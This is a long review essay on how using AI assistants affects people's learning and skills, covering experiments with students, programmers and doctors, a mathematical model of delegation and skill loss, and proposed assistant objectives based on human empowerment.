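*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which involved nearly 1,000 math students in three grades at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with only a textbook and notes, with a plain chatbot that used GPT-4, or with a guided version that gave hints and held back the answer. Each session ended with an exam on the same material, taken without AI.

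Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* reports that, during practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the guided group scored about the same. These are relative differences, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 out of 100, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

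An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The guided tutor prevented the harm, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice scores. An assistant that judged their progress by those scores would have greatly overestimated it. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

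We can't tell how much of the guided tutor's advantage came from holding back answers. The researchers had also given it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the plain chatbot got the problems right only about half the time. Some students who used the plain chatbot may have done badly in the exam because they had studied its wrong answers.

Adults can also learn less from a task when they use AI to finish it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half also had an assistant, GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

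The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

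The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, so they had more practice at fixing them. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group's lower scores reflect less learning rather than lost skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

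| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

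The 12 people who left most of the work or the error-fixing to the assistant averaged 33%. The 12 who used it to understand the code averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

The people in the table chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. A future experiment could randomly assign people to ask only about concepts or only for code. A score from two people is also weak evidence for any approach. The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible. An employee who expected to use the library for years might have asked for more explanations.

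Written help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to solve math problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from the human-tutor group's. The participants saw prepared hints, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT to do the next problem for them.

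### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants practiced with or without GPT-5, then did three problems without it. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. To measure persistence, the researchers gave participants a button to skip a problem.

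| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without AI: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The differences in problems solved were statistically significant in all three experiments. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third but not the second (p = 0.24).

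The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This check and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took alone before practicing. This removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

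Skipped problems counted as wrong, so we can estimate how much of each gap came from skipping. In the second experiment, the AI group solved 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved 83%. If the AI group had skipped only 7% of the problems and still solved 79% of their attempts, they would have scored 73% overall instead of 71%. Extra skipping therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 6-point gap. The same calculation gives about 6 of the 17 points in the first experiment and 6 of the 13 in the third. The true shares are probably smaller, since people tend to skip problems they would get wrong.

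The rest of the gap may not be lost skill either. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem. People who had copied the answer the first time had missed a chance to learn the method.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But skipping also saves effort and is more tempting for someone who expects to fail. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so the results may not apply to an accountant whose job depends on finishing. The researchers suggest that fast answers from AI make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't learn what they are capable of. They did not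 test either explanation.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in ability.

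Comparing the answer seekers with the whole control group, who solved 77%, slightly overstates the harm, because the control group includes both people who would have asked for answers and people who wouldn't have. Suppose the AI had no effect on people who asked for hints or ignored it. Together they solved 80%, so the would-be answer seekers in the control group must have solved about 75%. Asking for answers would then have lowered scores by 10 points, not 12.

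Another weakness is that the researchers could not watch participants to make sure they followed the request not to use other AI tools. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and relied on screen recordings for the main experiment.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

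Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who had practiced medicine for 28 years on average and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

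The share of patients in whom the doctors found precancerous growths (adenomas) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the study had no comparison clinics that continued without AI, and other things changed at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on that.

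The results on days with AI also raise doubts. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that the researchers cite, AI increased adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. In these clinics, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the clinics had AI. A change in patients or workload would explain low detection on days with and without AI, as would doctors becoming less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

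Regression to the mean may also have contributed. One clinic's rate started at 39.7% and fell by 12.1 points, the largest drop among the four clinics. An unusually high starting rate is often partly luck, so it tends to fall afterwards even if nobody's skill changes.

Switching the AI on and off at random can't resolve this, because the same doctors worked on both kinds of days and the AI might have affected them even when it was off. Researchers would need to randomly choose which clinics receive the AI first and follow the others over the same months.

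In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found no drop, after the AI was taken away, in the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
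|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI help, but this does not rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen by 5 points. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

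Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes doctors less attentive only while they expect its help, both results could be right. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

### When gains last or no harm appears

Some workers keep part of the benefit when AI fails. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the software, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software stopped working for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. The improvement was larger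 for those who had used it longer or had followed its suggestions more closely.

The agents seem to have learned from the software's suggestions, which drew on the habits of the most successful agents. Each suggestion showed a new agent how an expert might reply to a problem that would soon come up again, since customers often bring similar problems. The agent also had to read the suggestion and decide whether to send it, which takes more thought than copying the answer to a fraction problem.

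But nobody planned the outages as a test, and agents get faster with experience anyway. The researchers adjusted for time on the job, so their conclusion depends partly on how well that adjustment worked. A brief outage also shows little about how agents would have managed after a month without the software. Speed is only one part of skill, and an agent might reply faster by remembering useful phrases without getting better at diagnosing unfamiliar problems.

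In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found no average harm from one kind of help. They used the same kind of puzzle and the same unaided before-and-after tests as the experiment with hints for sale, but fixed the price of help and varied the amount. Of 132 people, 42 had no help, 47 could ask for the position of one object in each puzzle, and 43 could ask for the positions of three.

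In the final test, the group with three-position help did about as well as the group without AI. The group with one-position help did somewhat worse, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). That group had not done better while the help was available, either. The researchers suggest that help with one position interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, especially when they could already have worked out that position. If so, giving less help does not always protect learning.

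The puzzle experiment's finding of no average harm is imprecise. With 42 people in one group and 43 in the other, the margin of error is about 0.43 standard deviations either way. The experiment could easily have missed losses of the size Liu and colleagues found, which were 0.20 to 0.45 standard deviations.

The average may also hide opposite effects on weaker and stronger participants. The researchers split people into halves by how fast they correctly placed objects in the first test. In the final test, the weaker half placed 2.63 objects a minute after three-position help, compared with 3.36 for the weaker half of the group without AI. The stronger half placed 5.19, compared with 4.82. Weaker participants had asked for help on 37% of puzzles and stronger ones on 22%, so greater reliance might explain the pattern. But each half had only about 20 people, and the researchers tested the gap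 between strong and weak separately in each group, without reporting whether the two gaps differed by more than chance.

They also compared 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with people who had used no help but had scored similarly in the first test. In the final test, heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the matched non-users placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Matching on early scores doesn't remove differences in motivation, and someone losing interest in the puzzles might ask for more help and try less hard in the final test.

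### How much evidence there is

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports on a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford researchers who keep a database of papers on AI in education. Of the database's 1,686 papers, only 52 tested cause and effect, and only 10 of those involved US school students or teachers. Students generally learned more when AI explained ideas or gave them practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. The evidence is growing quickly. The researchers write that the review's previous edition, in March 2026, covered just 20 causal papers.

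Other, much more positive summaries may not be reliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 meta-analyses that had concluded that AI improves learning. O'Neill found that all 14 fell short of basic standards. One, for example, combined a study of physical education in elementary schools with one of simulations for medical students. Teachers and developers cannot work out what any one use of AI does from an average over such different uses.

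A few studies cover longer periods of ordinary use. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an analysis of a US math platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their results on text problems then fell relative to their results on graph problems. A general decline in effort or ability would not explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of problem, but a change that affected only text problems, such as weaker reading, could.

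Straight Arrow also reports on a study that followed secondary schools in China for about three years. The share of students using AI rose from almost none to about 80%, homework scores rose by 18%, and scores on exams taken without AI fell by 20%. This fits the Turkish results, but many other things can change in schools over three years.

The experiments that randomly assigned people to use AI were much shorter. The table shows how long people in the main studies used AI and when researchers measured how they performed without it.

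| People | Time with AI | Measurement without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students | Part of each of four class sessions | Later in the same session |
| Programmers learning Trio | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Online participants, fractions and reading | About 10 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Puzzle solvers | 20 minutes | After a short break |
| Polish doctors | Up to about 3 months | On AI-free days in the same months |
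| Norwegian doctors | Usually about 100 or more colonoscopies each | Over the following months |
| Customer-support agents | Up to several months | During outages of minutes or hours |

An immediate test can't show whether a deficit lasts. In the practice-and-decay equation, the gap between two people who practice equally shrinks over time. It halves every 1.7 weeks with a practice gain of 0.3 and a forgetting rate of 0.1 a week. Most of the deficit from a single session with AI would therefore disappear within about a month if people then worked alone, but people who went back to the assistant every day would keep missing the practice that closes the gap.

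## How reliance and skill affect each other over time

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who could use AI. At work, people usually decide for themselves, and those who do a task badly have more reason to hand it over. They then get less practice, which gives them even more reason to do so next time. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) use a mathematical model to work out where this loop leads in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*.

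### Two linked equations

The model follows a person's skill, θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and their delegation level, p, the share of tasks they hand to the AI. The first equation describes how skill changes:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term inside the brackets is learning, which grows with the share of tasks the person does alone, 1 − p, and with how much they still have to learn, 1 − θ. The second term is decay, which grows with the share they delegate, and Δ sets its strength. The factor in front, θ(1 − θ), keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly near either end.

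The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²]

A is the AI's skill, and κ is how quickly the person adjusts. The first square measures how bad the person's results are, and the second measures how bad the AI's are. The bracket is positive when the AI does better, so the person delegates more, and they delegate less when their own results are better.

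Suppose first that delegation can't change, perhaps because an employer fixes it. Skill then settles at a steady level, as in the earlier practice-and-decay equation:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With p = 0.3 and Δ = 2, this is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. The person ends up at this value whether they start as a novice or an expert.

### Two outcomes and a boundary

When a person chooses how much to delegate, the model has two stable outcomes. Either skill reaches 1 and the person stops delegating, or skill falls to 0 and the person delegates everything.

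Between them is a saddle point, an equilibrium that the slightest push can upset. There the person is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate, and they practice just enough to offset the decay in their skill. With A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 1/3. If the person delegates a little more, their skill falls below the AI's, which leads them to delegate even more.

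A boundary runs through the saddle and divides all possible starting points by where they lead. Solving the equations numerically with Δ = 2 and κ = 3 gives the highest delegation level from which a person still ends at high skill:

| Starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

Two people who start out similar can end up with very different levels of skill and reliance on AI. Suppose both have a skill of 0.4, the AI's skill is 0.5, and one initially delegates 20% of tasks to it while the other delegates 28%. Both delegate more at first because the AI is more skilled. But the first person gets enough practice to overtake the AI and then stops using it, while the second never catches up.

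A better AI lowers the boundary at every level of skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who delegates at all and whose skill isn't already perfect, some AI is good enough to lead them to low skill. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates 30% avoids this outcome with the weaker AI in the table but not with the stronger one, so an upgrade could lead them to low skill even if their habits were fine before it.

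### Early gains and later losses

The model measures bad results by a loss, where 0 is perfect:

loss = (1 − p)(1 − θ)² + p(1 − A)²

A person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 when working alone. Delegating 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 immediately lowers the loss to 0.33. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who starts below the AI's skill, this advantage over learning alone eventually disappears for good. It ends no later than when they would have reached the AI's skill by learning without it.

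For people who end at high skill, the remaining disadvantage shrinks toward zero. The person in this example ends at low skill, with a loss of 0.25, because the AI now does everything. This is worse than the 0 they would have approached by practicing, but better than the 0.33 they started with, so they would have little reason to suspect from their results that anything had gone wrong.

With a better AI, the problem can also take longer to show. In one of the paper's examples, the time until the AI user falls behind for good jumps from about 1.5 units to about 4 when the AI's skill reaches about 0.78. The user falls behind, pulls ahead again by delegating more to the capable AI, and later falls behind for good.

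People in this model never look ahead, but foresight would not necessarily prevent the loss. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill. With the settings from one of the paper's illustrations and a moderately useful AI, the decision-maker has the worker use it for an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11% at first and eventually settles 1.6% below where it started. The decision-maker accepts the eventual loss because the gains come first and later output is given less weight. In another version of the model, where the AI's usefulness depends less on expertise, experienced workers reach their full potential while novices lose all their skill.

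### Moving the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi propose three interventions. All of them change how much people delegate, and none changes how they learn.

The first is for people to reduce their reliance on the AI faster when they see they are doing better than it. This helps only those who start out better than the AI, because the rule has no effect on anyone the AI still beats, and so a beginner's boundary stays where it was.

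The second is to make delegating less attractive by a fixed amount, such as by adding steps before the AI will answer or by rewarding practice. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. Adding a penalty of 0.21 raises this to 0.25, which makes the AI as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. In the table, a person with a skill of 0.4 could then delegate up to 24% of tasks instead of 2%.

The third is for a teacher to penalize the AI work they detect by counting its loss as 1 − A instead of (1 − A)². If the teacher catches half of the work of an AI with a skill of 0.8, that AI becomes only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.65. But this penalty is weakest for the best AIs. Even if the teacher caught everything, an AI with a skill of 0.99 would still be as tempting as one with a skill of 0.9. The fixed cost of 0.21 would make it only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.54.

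A more direct option is to require some practice. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a very similar model to simulate requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI. They kept 92% more capability than in the baseline. The benefit depends heavily on how fast skill decays. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, the skill of a person who delegates the other 80% settles at 0.11 if Δ is 2, but at 0.43 if Δ is a third.

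### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured Δ for work with AI. At Δ = 2, delegated work erodes skill twice as strongly as practice builds it. The earlier examples of learning and decay used a practice gain of 0.3 and a forgetting rate of 0.1, which would make Δ about a third. With an AI skill of 0.5, this would move the saddle from a delegation level of 33% to 75%, and far more people would end at high skill.

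Huang and Vishnoi also show that if skill decays only to some default level instead of to zero, people who delegate everything end at that level, as long as the AI's skill is higher. With a default of 0.3, an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle moves from 33% to 56%.

In the basic model, people know exactly how good they and the AI are. If they overrate the AI, they behave as if it were that good, and more of them end up with low skill. Trust may not follow the AI's results that closely. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognized its flaws.

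Wu and colleagues argue that how much people think for themselves before asking for help matters more than the share of tasks they delegate. If they are right, that share may also be the wrong thing to track. *Open Questions* also describes a study of chess players in which whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with AI feedback.

People can learn from the AI's work too, as the customer-support agents seem to have done. Huang and Vishnoi allow for this by letting delegated work pull skill toward the AI's level with strength β. Someone who delegates everything then settles at:

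θ = βA / (β + Δ)

With β = 1, Δ = 2 and A = 0.9, this is 0.3 instead of 0. It is always below the AI's skill, so the person keeps delegating and both outcomes remain.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can learn to do better than the AI by studying its work. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) instead assumes that AI-assisted work moves people toward full mastery, though much more slowly than working alone. If we put this rule into Huang and Vishnoi's equations, make learning from delegated work a fifth as strong as learning from practice, and set Δ = 0.1, a person who delegates everything would reach a skill of 0.67. If the AI's skill is 0.5, they surpass it and stop delegating, so the low-skill outcome disappears. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill, which would protect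 experts from the decline that Huang and Vishnoi predict.

Models of whole populations do not always have two outcomes either. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulate people who copy successful peers and whose AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. Their model has two outcomes only if the effect of skill loss is stronger than the combined effect of this loss of originality and people's random changes of habit.

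*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) separates relearning from forgetting, which Huang and Vishnoi combine in Δ. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population that relies on AI can return to working without it, and the speed of forgetting determines how easily a population tips into reliance. A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects in the model. For example, if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a price cut that doubles AI's value to them for about 16 weeks can leave them dependent after the price goes back up.

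### Whether low skill is a bad outcome

The long-run loss in Huang and Vishnoi's model follows partly from the assumption that everyone who keeps practicing approaches perfection, while the AI never does. Suppose instead that a person's skill levels off at 0.8 and the AI's skill is 0.95. Working alone, the person has a loss of 0.04. Someone with no skill who delegates everything has a loss of only 0.0025 while the AI is available. If the delegator can do nothing without the AI, their average loss is higher than the other person's once the AI is unavailable more than about 4% of the time.

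Caosun and Aral reach a similar conclusion. In the illustration above, if the AI is just productive enough for the decision-maker to automate everything, the worker ends up with no skill, but output is 75% higher than without AI.

But a person without skill may be unable to give the AI good instructions or notice its mistakes. In another version of their model, Huang and Vishnoi let the quality of AI-assisted work depend partly on the user's skill. If the user's skill and the AI's count equally, a person with no skill using an AI with a skill of 0.9 achieves only 0.45. That person still does better with the AI than alone, so they keep delegating, but their loss is 0.30 instead of 0.01.

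### Data that could refute the model

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate A, κ and Δ from records of repeated tasks, but they demonstrate the method only on invented data. In their example, a person does 50 tasks in each of four periods and delegates between 20% and 38% of them, while their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The estimates of 2.38 for Δ and 4.59 for κ put the person on the low-skill side of the boundary.

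Real data would be much less clear. If each task is scored right or wrong, the 40 tasks the person does alone in the first period give a skill estimate with a standard error of about 0.075, which is larger than the changes of 0.02 to 0.04 between periods. Huang and Vishnoi also recommend measuring skill on randomly chosen tasks without AI, like the bookkeeper's planned trials.

Park and colleagues fitted their model to real mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fits closely, but the test is weak because most people in those years had no access to an AI that could do their schoolwork, and schools changed in many other ways.

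In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who repeatedly checked news with an AI relied on it more over time and got worse at spotting fake items on their own. This fits a slide toward low skill, but to support the idea of a boundary, a study would also have to find people whose reliance falls as their skill grows, and show that people's starting points predicted which way they went.

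Huang and Vishnoi name three findings that would count against their model:

- The side of the boundary on which people start does not predict how well they later do alone.
- Early reliance makes no difference to later skill among people who began equally skilled.
- A better AI does not lower the delegation level at which people begin to slide.

An experiment could test the second point by randomly assigning equally skilled beginners to delegate either a little or a lot for a few weeks, then letting everyone choose how much to delegate. If the assigned period leaves the two groups on opposite sides of the boundary, the gap in their unaided skill should widen afterward. If the heavy delegators have only missed some practice, the gap should shrink as both groups return to similar habits.

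## Whether maximizing present capability discourages learning

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the AI does whatever tasks people hand over and has no objective of its own. An assistant designed to protect what people can do might steer them away from the low-skill outcome, depending on how it measures ability and whether it accounts for how today's help affects what they can do later.

### Three objectives and their assumptions about skill

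Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to an ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward + c × empowerment of the person

The task reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight given to empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for tests with real people, so in those tests the assistant estimates it. It simulates ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measures how widely the end points vary. Because the actions are random, the estimate does not depend on the person's skill.

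After the simulated grid with heavy blocks, the researchers tested this shortcut on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. Twenty people played with two versions of a copilot that could alter their commands but couldn't see where they were meant to land. The players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included empowerment and 17% when it didn't. The empowerment copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing.

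The researchers tried to keep the players' own improvement from affecting the results by having everyone practice for 25 games beforehand and varying the order of the two copilots between players. These precautions make sense for comparing copilots, but the study can't show whether either copilot affected how well people learned to land alone.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* looks at how people actually behave instead of the best use they could make of their actions. Its objective, "effective empowerment", is:

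expected sum over time of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the person's action, and s⁺ is the state some random number of steps later. I is the information the action carries about s⁺. The discount γ sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be, and at γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. The assistant learns "successor representations", numerical summaries of which states tend to follow which actions, so it doesn't have to simulate the future.

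The tests used a harder version of the same grid, with up to ten blocks, and the cooking game Overcooked. No real people took part, and the cook in Overcooked was a simulation that imitated human players. In one kitchen, the team scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The assistant takes the person's way of acting as given, so it can adapt after the person improves but cannot plan for the improvement.

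Heitzig and Potham start from goals and use the capability score described at the start. For a goal g that the person has not yet reached in state s, it is:

C_g(s) = γ_h × expected C_g(next state)

Here γ_h is the discount for delay. To get a person's power in bits, they sum over every goal the person might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals that a person can reliably attain. With the suggested value of 2, two goals that someone can certainly attain add up to 2, which is 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits. Further formulas combine these values across people and over time, with extra weight on the people and moments with the least power.

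C_g comes from a model of how the person would pursue each goal, so a more skilled person has more power. But the only simulation so far did not involve skill. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot to help a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. The person could not have opened the door, and the robot had no way to teach them.

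### Measures that ignore skill or penalize it

Some of these measures would not reward teaching even if it took no time or effort. If an assistant taught the user of the mislabeled panel what each button does, she would start getting the outcomes she wants, but her empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

Effective empowerment can even fall as people improve. Suppose a bookkeeper can treat an entry in four ways, each with a different result, and only one is right. If she picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, her choice carries 1.36 bits of information about the result. If she improves to 95%, it carries only 0.37 bits, because her choice is now easy to predict. The measure would not fall like this if she wanted different results on different days, because her choices would vary with her goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over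 a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward, but the proof assumes that their goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, whereas nearly all bookkeepers want the accounts to be right.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study how these measures are related. They introduce a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that:

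floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The lower bound on empowerment rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power. If a person can reliably attain whichever goal they pursue, the outcome must reveal a lot about which goal that was, and their actions must have at least that much influence on the outcome. The reverse doesn't hold, because empowerment can be high even when no goal is attainable, as with the seven irrelevant switches described at the start.

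Goal revelation can also be high when no goal is attainable. Suppose a device has two settings, each of which produces its intended outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way. An observer who sees the result gains 0.9 bits about which outcome the user wanted. If someone swaps the wiring, the observer still gains as much, but the user never gets the right outcome, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

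These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations where every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best situation in 57.8% of the sets of 50, while goal revelation and the attainment floor agreed in 41.8%. The researchers do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Their guarantees also apply to the modeled person, so they hold for a real person only as far as the model is accurate.

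They suggest using interaction records to monitor how much power a deployed system's users retain. They calculate a minimum for goal revelation from the share of attempts that succeed. If every result satisfies exactly one of four goals, a success rate of 95% implies at least 1.63 bits, while a rate of 35% implies at least 0.04. But if someone always works with an assistant, the records contain only aided results, so the calculated minimum could stay at 1.63 bits while the person's unaided success rate fell to 35%.

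### Doing the task or teaching it

Suppose an assistant maximizes the expected number of tasks done correctly, an objective that rewards skill. It can do today's task itself, with a 95% chance of success, and leave the person's unaided skill at 0.35. Or it can teach the person, which lowers today's chance of success to 60% but raises their unaided skill to 0.70. The same task will come up N more times, and each time the assistant will be unavailable with probability q. When it is available, it does the task with a 95% chance of success.

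Using the earlier formula that mixes aided and unaided ability, the expected numbers of successes are:

- Doing: 0.95 + N × [(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.35]
- Teaching: 0.60 + N × [(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.70]

The difference between them is 0.35 × (Nq − 1), so teaching is better when Nq, the expected number of later tasks without the assistant, exceeds 1. With 40 later tasks and a 5% chance that the assistant is unavailable on each, Nq is 2 and teaching gains 0.35 successes. If the chance is 1%, Nq is 0.4 and teaching loses 0.21. If the assistant is always available, Nq is 0 and teaching has no benefit under this objective, however many tasks lie ahead.

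Teaching can win in this calculation only because the assistant treats skill as part of the state it predicts and because later tasks count. If the model kept unaided skill at 0.35 whatever the assistant did, teaching would mean 0.35 fewer successes today and no predicted gain later. If tasks continue indefinitely and each counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the later ones together count as much as 99 tasks at full weight, so teaching wins when q is above about 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, q has to exceed about 11%. If only the present task counts, teaching never wins.

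Forgetting acts as a further discount. If the task comes up once a week and the forgetting rate is 0.1, one lesson adds up to about 9.5 weeks of full benefit even when future benefits are not otherwise discounted, so q must exceed about 10.5%. With a forgetting rate of 0.025, the threshold is about 2.5%. The forgetting rate is rarely clear from ordinary records, so an assistant could easily make the wrong choice even with the right objective.

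Heitzig and Potham's emphasis on moments of low power favors teaching. With the simplest settings of their formulas, each moment adds a penalty equal to 1 divided by the sum over goals. If the person has 20 goals like this task and one that already holds, teaching scores higher once Nq exceeds about 0.35 instead of 1, though it still never does when q is 0.

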